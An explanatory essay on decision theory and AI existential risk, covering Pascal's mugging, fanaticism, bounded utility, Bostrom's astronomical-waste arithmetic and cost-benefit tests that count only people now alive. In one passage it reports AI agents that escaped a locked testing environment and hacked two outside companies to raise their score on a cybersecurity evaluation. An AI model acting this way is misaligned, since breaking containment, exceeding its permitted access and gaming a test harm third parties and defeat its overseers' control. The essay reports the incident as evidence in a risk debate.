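# Do Arguments for Existential Risk from AI Depend on Extreme or Unbounded Outcomes?

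## What it means for an argument to rest on extreme values

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe. Many AI researchers and philosophers think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause one. Some of them add that reducing this risk is among the most valuable things a government, a charity or a young person choosing a career can do. Part of their reason is how much humanity would lose, which includes everyone now alive and perhaps a very long future with a great many people in it. The stakes are the difference in value between survival and catastrophe. If the stakes are large enough, even a slight reduction in the risk is worth a lot.

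Critics object that this reasoning can make almost any demand look reasonable, because even a tiny probability can be multiplied by a large enough number. They often call the mistake Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed thief persuades a philosopher to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems worth the loss. Defenders reply that the probabilities aren't tiny, that the lives of people now alive are enough to justify the conclusion, or that the arithmetic is sound. Judging between the two sides requires a few ideas from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain.

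### Expected value and utility

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* has a simple example. A bet on a fair coin toss costs a dollar and pays three dollars on heads and nothing on tails. You end up two dollars ahead or one dollar behind, with equal probability, so the expected value of playing is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 50 cents. Not playing is worth zero, so you should play. If heads paid only two dollars, the expected value of playing would also be zero, and it would make no difference whether you played.

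The same calculation applies to lives. Suppose a health ministry can fund either a programme that will save 50 people for certain or a research project with a 1-in-100 chance of saving 10,000. The project has an expected value of 100 lives, twice that of the programme, although it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

A minister might reasonably object to that. In this example, value is the number of lives saved. Utility is the scale on which a decision-maker rates outcomes, and it need not rise in proportion to how much good they contain. Orthodox decision theory requires only that people choose as if they were maximizing the expectation of some utility function, and does not specify which one. A cautious minister could use the square root of the number of lives saved, and the programme would then have by far the higher expected utility.

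A scale is bounded if no outcome's value can exceed some fixed limit, and unbounded otherwise. The cautious minister's square-root scale is unbounded. Square roots grow slowly but never stop growing, so the minister switches to the project if it might save more than 500,000 people. An example of a bounded scale is one where the utility of saving *n* lives is *n*/(*n* + 1,000). Saving more lives is always better on this scale, but the utility never reaches 1.

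| Utility of saving *n* lives | 50 lives for certain | 1% chance of 10,000 | 1% chance of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* (unbounded) | 50 | 100 | 10,000 |
| √*n* (unbounded) | 7.07 | 1 | 10 |
| *n*/(*n* + 1,000) (bounded) | 0.048 | 0.0091 | 0.00999 |

In the bottom row, the project can never be the better option. Its expected utility stays below 0.01 even if it might save a trillion people, because an outcome with probability *p* can add at most *p* times the utility limit. This is why boundedness matters to arguments about extreme outcomes.

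### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, left behind some notes in which he argued that we should bet on God's existence, whether or not we can prove it. He began with even odds, and remarked that a gambler offered three lives for a stake of one would be foolish to refuse. Then he noticed that an eternity of happiness makes the even odds unnecessary. In the modern reconstruction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, wagering for God brings an infinite reward if God exists, and every other combination of choice and fact has some finite value. Let *p* be the probability that God exists. The expected utility of wagering for God is then

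*p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × (a finite number) = ∞,

while wagering against God has a finite expectation. Any positive *p* gives the same result, so there is no point in arguing about how likely God is.

The standard objections mostly attack the infinity. Other possible gods might offer infinite rewards for other conduct, and it isn't obvious that infinite utility makes sense. Infinite utility also erases distinctions we'd like to keep. If you toss a coin to decide whether to wager for God, you still have some chance of heaven, so your expected utility is as infinite as the believer's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* raises a more technical difficulty. Theorists usually derive expected utility from axioms. One of these, continuity, requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to you as B. If A is infinitely good,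 no such gamble exists, since every chance of A beats B. Alan Hájek has argued that rationality doesn't require continuity, so this objection is not decisive either.

### Pascal's mugging

None of these objections helps much against a finite version. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows denote repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The number in the threat, which has one more arrow, is finite but too large for anyone to write out in digits.

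Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, worried about how a reasoning machine might assign probabilities. Formal versions of Occam's razor halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of information needed to specify it. Magic powers take many bits to specify, so the threat starts out with a tiny probability. But adding an arrow takes only a few more bits and increases the number of victims beyond comprehension, so the stake grows much faster than the probability shrinks. You also can't dismiss the threat by supposing that some other wizard might kill as many people if you *do* pay. It is easy to say that rival gods cancel out when the stakes are infinite, but with finite stakes the two probabilities would have to match exactly, because any difference between them, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else.

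Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he could not satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the calculation. He feared that an AI without the human instinct to laugh would act on it.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, restated the problem as a dialogue with simpler numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to give Pascal ten times the contents of his wallet tomorrow if he hands it over tonight. Pascal refuses because he puts the chance of the mugger keeping such a promise at perhaps 1 in 1,000. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal reasonably answers that the chance of receiving that much money is far lower.

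So the mugger changes currency. He claims magical powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to honour any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, which the mugger calls 1 Util. An offer of 10¹⁶ extra happy days would break even. The mugger offers 10¹⁸:

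10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 Utils, against a wallet worth 1.

Pascal has already said that his utility function is unbounded, that he counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000, and that he doesn't believe in risk aversion. On those assumptions, giving up his wallet has an expected gain of about 99 Utils, so he hands it over.

Being more sceptical would not have helped Pascal. If he had put the probability at 10⁻³⁰, the mugger could have promised 10³² days, and the product would again have been 100. For any probability *p* that Pascal names, an offer of more than 1/*p* days is worth more than the wallet.

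Baumann (2009), replying to Bostrom in the same journal, pointed out that the mugger reveals the size of the reward only after Pascal has committed himself to a probability. Pascal could instead have kept to the policy he used for money and lowered the probability as the promised reward grew. If he thought the chance of receiving *N* extra days was 1 in 2*N*, every offer would be worth half a day and he would keep his wallet. This may be a good defence against Bostrom's mugger, but Yudkowsky's version challenges it. Some gigantic numbers have very short descriptions, so a probability that depends on how much information a claim contains can't fall as fast as 1/*N* for every *N*.

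The other obvious defence is a bounded utility function. With a limit of a trillion Utils, a 10⁻¹⁶ chance could never be worth more than a ten-thousandth of a Util, so Pascal could refuse any offer the mugger made. But the limit has to be low enough. If Pascal's utility rose in proportion to happy days up to a ceiling of 10¹⁸, the mugger's final offer would still count at full value.

### Fanaticism

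Philosophers call the disposition that gets Pascal into trouble fanaticism. It is the thesis that any probability, however small, can outweigh a sure good if the possible gain is large enough. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) frames it as the question of whether you should be willing to accept any finite loss for a tiny probability of an astronomical gain, provided that the gain is big enough. Tarsney uses a more exact statement elsewhere: for every probability *p* greater than zero and every good outcome *g*, there is some outcome *g*\* such that rationality requires you to prefer a chance *p* of *g*\* to getting *g* for sure. Anti-fanaticism is the opposite requirement that, for some *p* and some *g*, you prefer *g* for sure to any good at probability *p* or less.

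Fanaticism follows if you maximize expected value and value has no upper limit. If getting nothing has a value of zero, we can choose a *g*\* whose value is greater than the value of *g* divided by *p*, so that a probability *p* of getting *g*\* has a higher expected value than getting *g* for certain. If value is bounded, no such *g*\* exists when *p* is small enough.

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) states the thesis for both good and bad outcomes. The version for bad outcomes fits the prevention of catastrophe better: for every bad outcome, there is a more extreme disaster such that even a tiny chance of it is worse. Someone who believes this will accept a large, certain loss to reduce the probability of a sufficiently terrible event by a tiny amount.

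Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, compares saving one life for certain with a lottery that will probably turn out worse but has a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives. Expected value theory favours the lottery if the prize is good enough, however tiny the chance. Most people find this counterintuitive, because it seems wrong to let someone die for such a gamble. Wilkinson defends choosing the lottery, but there are serious arguments on both sides.

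Fanaticism commits people to little in any particular case. It implies that some prize would be large enough to outweigh a given loss, but not that the prize on offer is that large. A fanatic can therefore turn down an appeal to fund AI safety because the stakes are too small, and someone who rejects fanaticism can accept the same appeal because the probability is not small enough for their objection to apply.

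### Large, unbounded and infinite

People on both sides tend to run together very large stakes, unbounded stakes and infinite stakes.

The death of eight billion people and the loss of 10¹⁸ happy days are both very large stakes, but they are finite. A small enough probability would make the expected loss small, and there is an answer to whether the actual probability is that low.

Stakes are unbounded when there is no largest possible outcome, even though each outcome is finite. However small a nonzero probability is, some outcome is large enough to compensate for it, so the mugger can keep raising his offer. Unboundedness is a property of the whole scale, so you can't detect it from a single number. An argument that uses a very large number may still work on a bounded scale with a high upper limit.

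An infinite stake is a single outcome, like Pascal's heaven, that exceeds every finite amount. Any positive probability of it is enough for the argument, without raising the stake. Objections to infinity are therefore good objections to Pascal's wager, but not to an argument whose numbers are merely huge. Bostrom's mugger makes the same point when Pascal starts to doubt the mathematics of infinity, assuring him that his powers are "strictly finite".

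### The accusation against arguments about AI

Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) brought the mugger into the debate about existential risk. In the paper, the mugger returns to exploit Pascal's descendant, who also maximizes expected utility. This time he needs no magic, because he can draw on research about existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

The strongest version of the accusation starts with an advocate who says that survival would open up a future of 10⁴⁰ good lives and that a certain project has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of securing it. The expected gain is 10²⁰ lives, which no hospital or vaccine can match. But nobody has measured the 10⁻²⁰, and nobody could. If a critic proposes 10⁻³⁰ instead, the expected gain is still ten billion lives, and if that isn't enough, the advocate can add more centuries or more planets to the future. Evidence about AI never affects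 the verdict. Meanwhile, people alive now go without the money and work that go into the project. On this view, anyone who would refuse the mugger should refuse the advocate for the same reason.

Some people seem to have argued this way. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* warns against "reckless appeals to astronomical stakes" that treat the probability as something one can basically ignore. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* mocks the claim that a one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving the future would make a project the most important thing a person could work on. Both essays deny that the usual case for working on AI safety has this form.

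The objection that an argument rests on extreme values includes at least five separate criticisms, and an argument could be open to some but not others. Bostrom's Pascal is a useful comparison because nearly all of them apply to his reasoning.

1. Does the argument need the enormous number? Pascal's does. Had the mugger offered a mere 10¹⁵ days, the expected gain would have been a tenth of a day and Pascal would have kept his wallet. An argument about AI that recommends the same action after someone cuts the stakes to a modest figure is in a different position.

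2. Is the relevant probability tiny? A mugging takes both very high stakes and a very small probability, as the forum's reference entry *Pascal's mugging* stresses, and critics sometimes use the label when only the stakes are extreme. But there are two candidates for the relevant probability. Baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe if the decision-maker does nothing further, and people who work on AI safety often put it at 10% or more. Risk reduction is the amount by which a particular action lowers that probability. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that only the second one counts, and it could be minute even if the first is large.

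3. Does the expected value exist? A single offer of 10¹⁸ days has a perfectly good expected value. If Pascal must also consider every other offer that a stranger might conceivably make good on, the sum may never settle on a number. The St. Petersburg game, an old puzzle about a coin-tossing bet, shows how this can happen.

4. Would new evidence reverse the conclusion? Lower Pascal's probability from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁹ and his expected gain falls from 100 Utils to a tenth of one, so he should keep the wallet. It's hard to see what he could learn in a dark alley that would tell him which figure is right. A verdict that a small change in the evidence would reverse is fragile, and one can ask how far the evidence about AI would have to move before the recommendation changed.

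5. Is the decision rule acceptable? Pascal tells the mugger that he can find no flaw in the mathematics, and given his probability and his utility function there isn't one. Someone who still thinks he should have kept the wallet has to give up either the unbounded utility function or the practice of ranking options by their expectation, and then live with whatever the replacement implies in other cases.

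## Writing the argument out and finding the number that carries it

It's easy to lose track of which quantity matters when someone argues for reducing existential risk in ordinary prose. Writing the argument as a multiplication helps:

expected benefit = risk reduction × stakes.

You then compare the benefit with the cost, or with the most good you could do by spending the same money or time on something else.

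Suppose a foundation could spend $10 million on a programme that would lower the risk of human extinction this century from 5% to 4.99%, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. If the stakes are the lives of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the expected benefit is 800,000 lives, at $12.50 each. The best health charities need about $3,500 to save a life, so a foundation that believes these numbers should fund the programme. The initial 5% makes almost no difference, since a programme that lowered the risk from 90% to 89.99% for the same price would be just as cost-effective.

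An advocate who appeals to future generations will put a much larger number than 8 billion in the second factor. The argument depends on that larger number if the recommended action beats the alternative with it but not with 8 billion. If the action still beats the alternative with 8 billion, you can disagree with the advocate about the value of future people, or about how many there will be, and still accept the recommendation.

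You can also work backwards to the break-even death toll. At $3,500 a life, the foundation's $10 million would save about 2,900 people through health charities. A 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing a disaster is worth the same if the disaster would kill about 29 million people. The programme would be a good buy even if the catastrophe killed far fewer people than are alive today.

The substitution works best for extinction. An existential catastrophe can also leave everyone alive, for instance if AI systems permanently took control of the world but treated people tolerably well. Most of the loss would then fall on later generations, so counting the catastrophe as 8 billion deaths would overstate the harm to people now alive.

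### Bostrom's argument from the size of the future

The best-known argument from enormous stakes is in *Astronomical Waste* by Bostrom (2003), who later wrote a dialogue about Pascal's mugger. Bostrom considered how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own. He estimated that, even if they all had biological bodies, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second that settlement was delayed.

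Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible should care much more about developing technology safely than about developing it quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, but our choices are likely to change when we settle them by only years or decades. Losing one percentage point of the chance of a billion-year future is as bad as losing 10 million years of that future, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

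The loss from delaying settlement and the gain from lowering existential risk are both measured in lives in the same settled galaxies, so the number of people cancels out. It makes no difference whether those galaxies would hold 10 trillion people or a thousand times as many. The comparison depends on how long the future would last. If it would last a billion years, a precaution that delays settlement by one year has to lower existential risk by at least one in a billion to be worth it. That's not a demanding condition, but it means Bostrom went slightly too far when he wrote that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing.

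The size of the future population matters again when the alternative is a health programme. Bostrom told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority, and that argument needs a very large future population. He thought one could agree without being a strict utilitarian. It would be enough to hold that a person's welfare counts for no less when many others are also happy or when it comes later, and even these conditions could be relaxed a little.

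Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that, even on a conservative estimate of the stakes, reducing existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. One millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so the expected benefit reaches 100 million lives only if at least 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, which is over a million times the present population. If only the 8 billion people alive today are counted, the expected benefit is 80 lives.

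Eighty lives is still a lot, but whether it justifies the spending depends on the cost. At $3,500 a life, health charities could save eighty people for $280,000. If Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk cost less than that, the argument would work without counting future generations, but at a billion dollars it would work only if they were counted.

In the same paper, Bostrom considered a future full of digital minds. He gave a very high estimate of their number only a 1% chance of being right, and still concluded that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That reduction is 10⁻²⁰. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, it saves less than a ten-billionth of a life in expectation, which isn't worth a cent, so his conclusion depends entirely on the size of the future.

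Both claims are about how much a given reduction in risk would be worth. Bostrom wasn't estimating how much anyone's work reduces the risk, and someone can accept his arithmetic while believing that much larger reductions are achievable. To use one of his examples to argue for a particular project, someone has to add the claim that the project reduces the risk by about the amount in the example.

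Bostrom also ran a version of the substitution test. In the last part of the 2003 paper, he asked what follows if our obligations are only to people who exist or will exist anyway, so that the absence of possible future people is no loss. Extinction would then shorten the lives of the six billion people alive at the time by an average of perhaps 40 years. He judged this a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, which made reducing existential risk "a very important but not completely dominating concern". Which problem someone should work on would depend on detailed calculations about where that person could contribute most.

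But Bostrom then reintroduced the enormous number by arguing that some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies, if medicine learned to halt ageing. He thought it unwarranted to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%. If a person can go on benefiting from billions of extra years, even that chance has an astronomical expected value. So the test works only if the 8 billion lives are assumed to be of ordinary length and quality, because otherwise the calculation still includes extreme stakes.

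The choice between speed and safety also changes when only present people count, as Bostrom recognized, because some of them will die waiting for new medicine. If slowing AI down by a year would postpone cures that could have saved 10 million people, the delay has to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 800 to make up for those deaths. This counts only the 8 billion people now alive, with one ordinary life each. A reduction of one in a billion was enough when we counted a billion-year future. Two people could agree about everything AI is likely to do and still disagree about a proposed slowdown because only one of them counts future people.

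### Arguments that leave out the size of the future

Many of the people now warning about AI, including many who work in the industry, don't argue like this. By July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary.

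The blogger thezvi reprinted the letter, which is only a few paragraphs long, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories mention a "dramatically better future" that AI could help create, but not how many people would live in it. They worry that AI companies will soon automate AI research, and that AI systems' capabilities may then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They don't mention extinction or give any probabilities.

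So the letter doesn't provide a figure for either factor, the reduction in risk or the stakes. It is persuasive because the signatories request little. They want governments to prepare for a slowdown, and they don't call for one now. As thezvi argued, people can support this request even if they doubt the stronger claims about AI. Someone who thinks the preparations would be a small burden needs only a modest product of risk reduction and stakes to justify them. The same person could consistently oppose an actual slowdown, which would be a far larger burden.

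Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter was too mild. In comments quoted by thezvi, he complained that experts disagree about whether AI has "a 2–20% chance or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilization", and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented Pascal's mugging, had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The title sums up the book's thesis about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities.

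This argument depends on a large probability. At the lowest figure in Soares's range, a 2% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. But the bridge analogy makes the rest of the calculation look easier than it is. Closing a bridge removes the whole danger, one authority can do it, and commuters can usually find another road. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, which would remove most of the danger if it worked. A reader deciding whether to write to a politician or give up a job has a much smaller chance of bringing that about, and has to use that smaller number in the formula.

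Others point to harm that AI systems have already done. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, a week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. The agents hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

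That incident is one of two reasons Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave for slowing down when he wrote about the letter's theme in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) listed the risks as losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. His other reason, as Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarized it, was that AI systems are getting better at building more advanced AI systems, which could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control it. Neither reason involves how many people might live in the distant future.

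A break-in at two companies is far less serious than an existential catastrophe, however. One could favour slowing down to prevent more and worse break-ins, without considering existential risk. Or one could treat the incident as evidence that AI systems might do something far more destructive. Amodei seems to have meant at least partly the second. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported his warning that more capable versions of such systems could be significantly more dangerous. On this reading, the incident raises the estimated probability of a catastrophe but doesn't change how bad one would be, and someone has to judge how much the probability rises.

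In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also addressed risk reduction, the factor that writers on AI risk most often leave out. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He wrote that the size of the risk was "something we could change with our actions", because it depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems and whether they hold back a system that looks unsafe. He didn't say how much these actions would reduce the risk, but for somebody deciding what to do, knowing that the risk can be reduced is more useful than knowing the baseline risk.

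The omission is common. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* collects eleven arguments. One is that humans control the world because they are cleverer than other animals, and would lose control to a cleverer "species" of machine. Another is that developers produce AI systems by adjusting random ones until they behave well, without understanding how they work, and that machines nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted effects. None of the eleven involves multiplying by the number of future people. They are arguments that a catastrophe could happen, and for several of them the list includes the objection that they don't show how likely it is. Even if one of them succeeds, you still have to find out how a given action would affect the danger and what it would cost.

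Some writers appeal to the future without putting a number on it. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an article from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, argues that civilisation's first priority should be to survive, because if it does, it can still deal with its other problems and go on to something much better, whereas extinction is final. The future is plainly part of this argument, but even without it, the death of everyone alive would be a reason to prevent extinction. Whether that reason is enough depends, again, on what we would have to give up to survive.

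### The test with real estimates

Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* contains the numbers for a complete calculation. He begins with a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer from a group of forecasters with good records on short-term questions. He assumes that a tenth of this risk comes from biotechnology. For the cost of reducing it, he uses an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that $250 billion spent on protection against engineered and accidental outbreaks would cut the biotechnology risk by at least 1% of its level. The total risk reduction is therefore

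0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵,

or a thousandth of a percentage point. Dividing by $250 billion gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per dollar.

To estimate the stakes, Tarsney supposes that 10 billion people will live in each century for the next billion years, which makes 10¹⁷ lives. A dollar then saves four lives in expectation, far more than any health charity does. The $3,500 benchmark is the charity evaluator GiveWell's January 2025 estimate of the cost of saving a life through a programme that gives children vitamin A.

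If we replace 10¹⁷ with 8 billion, a dollar saves about three ten-millionths of a life. Saving one life then costs about $3.1 million, nearly 900 times as much as it does through the vitamin programme. A donor with these beliefs who gives to biosecurity instead of vitamins is relying on the lives of future generations to justify that choice.

Tarsney also mentions a more optimistic estimate, which Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours published in 2017. Todd thought that spending $100 billion on reducing extinction risk could lower it by one percentage point, for example from 4% to 3%. Each dollar would then reduce the risk by 10⁻¹³, which is 2,500 times as much, and saving one of the 8 billion people now alive would cost $1,250.

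| | Millett and Snyder-Beattie (biotechnology) | Todd (all extinction risks) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction per dollar | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹³ |
| Cost per life if 10¹⁷ lives are at stake | 25 cents | a hundredth of a cent |
| Cost per life if 8 billion lives are at stake | $3.1 million | $1,250 |
| Stakes needed to match $3,500 per life | 7 trillion lives | 2.9 billion lives |

If Todd is right, reducing extinction risk beats the best health charities even if we give future people no weight, and even if the catastrophe kills only half of humanity. If the biotechnology estimate is closer to the truth, the case for giving requires about 7 trillion lives to be at stake. That is nearly 900 times the present population but far fewer than 10¹⁷. A future of 70,000 years with 10 billion people a century would contain 7 trillion people. So even an argument that fails the substitution test may require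 only a small part of the future that its author describes.

A figure like "1%" means different things in different estimates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1% is a fraction of an already small risk, whereas Todd's is a full percentage point of the total. On Tarsney's assumptions, confusing the two would produce an error of a factor of a thousand. Tarsney also assumes that every dollar of a $250 billion programme has the same effect. The first few million dollars might instead fund the most useful work and achieve far more than their share, or they might achieve nothing until the rest of the money arrives.

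A higher baseline risk wouldn't by itself make the biotechnology spending as cost-effective as the vitamin programme. In the same survey, the median specialist in existential risks put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%. Using 6% instead of 1% lowers the cost of saving a present life to about $520,000, which is still about 150 times the cost through the vitamin programme. With 8 billion lives at stake, a project would match the vitamin programme if it reduced the risk by one percentage point for $280 billion. Whether a given project meets that threshold depends on what it would achieve, which a survey of how worried people are doesn't measure.

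Neither estimate is specific to AI. Reducing the risk from AI might be cheaper or more expensive than reducing the risk from engineered viruses, so there's no good reason to apply the $3.1 million or the $1,250 to AI. Tarsney notes that published estimates of how much risk reduction money can buy are hard to find, and that they arguably depend on guesswork even more than estimates of the risk itself do.

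The calculation also depends on who is deciding. If only present people count, a donor who would otherwise give to the vitamin programme should reject a project that costs $3.1 million per life. The government of a rich country, which will often spend several million dollars to prevent one death, might reasonably accept it. The head of an AI company who can delay a dangerous system might lower the risk by far more than any donor could, and the main sacrifice would be lost business. So asking whether "the argument for reducing existential risk" depends on extreme stakes makes little sense without specifying who is deciding and which estimate they accept. It may depend on them for a donor who accepts the biotechnology estimate, but not for a government official or a donor who agrees with Todd.

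### Which argument a critic should answer

An example with numbers for AI itself is older. Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, asked critics to stop using the comparison because it doesn't address the reasons that most people in the field have for working on AI safety. He described what such a person might believe:

- There is a 10% chance that humanity will create a superintelligence within 100 years.
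- There is a 30% chance that people can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier.
- Five suitable researchers who start now and spend their careers on it would raise the odds of solving it by a hundredth of that, or 0.3 percentage points.

Together the five have a 0.03% chance of making such an AI significantly safer, or 0.006 percentage points each. Wiblin pointed out that this reasoning doesn't involve any enormous value. He compared the researchers to voters, who have a small but real chance of deciding an election, and to scientists looking for a cure for malaria.

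He didn't multiply by any stakes, but it's easy to do. If an unsafe superintelligence would kill everyone, a 0.006-percentage-point share is worth 480,000 present lives. If a researcher's whole career costs $10 million in salary and equipment, that comes to about $21 per life, so the argument easily passes the substitution test.

Most of that room exists because the field was so small. Wiblin thought his team plausible because five people would increase the effort then devoted to AI safety by 20%, which implies that only about 25 people were working on it. If the benefit depends on the proportional increase, five people who join a field a hundred times as large achieve a hundredth as much, and the cost rises to about $2,100 per life. In a field a thousand times as large, it would be $21,000, and the researcher would save more present lives by earning money and giving it to health charities.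 Someone choosing a career today therefore can't simply reuse the 2015 answer. But Wiblin's 10% for superintelligence within a century looks low to many people now, and a higher figure would lower the cost proportionally.

Wiblin was happy for critics to call his numbers too optimistic, to doubt whether anyone can tell if today's work helps or harms, or to argue for waiting. He thought some of these positions had strong arguments behind them. He objected only to dismissing the whole subject with a label.

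Several readers replied that the label "Pascal's mugging" fitted what they had heard. One wrote that most of the arguments they came across for reducing existential risk were Bostrom-style arguments, and asked whether calling them Pascal's mugging wasn't the only response. Another quoted a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom that described his calculation about a billionth of a billionth of one per cent. This reader said critics would keep talking about muggings as long as the most prominent academic defender argued like that. Someone else reported that Bostrom denied putting the argument to the journalist that way, and got the reply that the journalist had taken it from Bostrom's own paper.

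A defender in the discussion guessed that Bostrom would put the chance of a collective effort succeeding above 1%. On this account, the tiny probabilities are a fallback for answering someone who insists that the work will almost certainly fail. Bostrom may well have meant them that way, but the comparison with the mugger fits this fallback best. Refuting the fallback does not refute Wiblin's argument, though an advocate who retreats to it whenever somebody questions the probabilities can't reasonably object to the comparison.

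One commenter thought the astronomical argument was in a sense the strongest, because it has the strongest implications, even if it isn't the most robust. The two estimates in the table show how much stronger its implications are. On Todd's figures, an advocate who counts only present people can claim that reducing extinction risk does nearly three times as much good per dollar as the vitamin programme. That is a reason to move some money, but a modest error in the estimate would cancel it. If the advocate counts 10¹⁷ future lives, the same dollar does 35 million times as much good, and hardly any other cause can compete. To support this second conclusion, the advocate has to defend the estimate of how many future lives there could be, even if the case for the first conclusion is sound.

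## Recalculating with only people now alive counted

Several economists and philosophers think governments have good reason to spend much more on reducing existential risk even if only people now alive count. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which officials already use to judge safety rules, supports far more work on AI risk than is being done now. But the same method can also support developing advanced AI despite the risk, because people now alive might gain a great deal from it.

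### The value of a statistical life

An official considering a safety rule has to compare its cost with the deaths it would prevent. Economists put a dollar value on preventing those deaths by asking what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is a price for small risks spread over many people, and it doesn't mean that anyone would accept $10 million to die.

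US agencies routinely value preventing one death at about $10 million or more, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). A transport department that uses $10 million should install crash barriers costing $30 million if they will save five people, but not if they will save two.

The same method applies to extinction risk. Valuing the lives of about 340 million Americans at $10 million each gives a total of $3.4 quadrillion. Multiplying that total by the reduction in extinction risk gives the most that the US government should pay for the reduction.

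| Reduction in the risk of extinction | American lives saved on average | Most the US should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 3.4 million | $34 trillion |
| 0.01 percentage points | 34,000 | $340 billion |
| 1 in a million | 340 | $3.4 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 3.4 | $34 million |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | practically none | less than a cent |

The last two rows use the risk reductions from Bostrom's examples. The $34 trillion in the first row is less reliable than it looks, because it is more than the country produces in a year. People who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk.

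It also matters whose lives a government counts. At $3.1 million per life, the biosecurity programme in Tarsney's example easily passes the American test, but that figure is based on lives worldwide. If the United States paid the whole $250 billion and counted only its own citizens, each life would cost about $74 million, and the programme would fail. It could pass only if other countries shared the cost or the United States also counted foreign lives.

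### What longtermism adds

Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They contrast this with an argument from longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the far future. They think the longtermist argument goes too far because it implies that governments should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

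In Tarsney's future of 10¹⁷ lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in ten billion would save ten million lives in expectation. If each life is worth $10 million, governments should be willing to pay $100 trillion for that reduction, nearly everything the world produces in a year. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same reduction saves 0.8 lives in expectation and is worth $8 million. Citizens would be unlikely to vote for spending $100 trillion, and Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments can't let the longtermist argument guide their policy on catastrophes.

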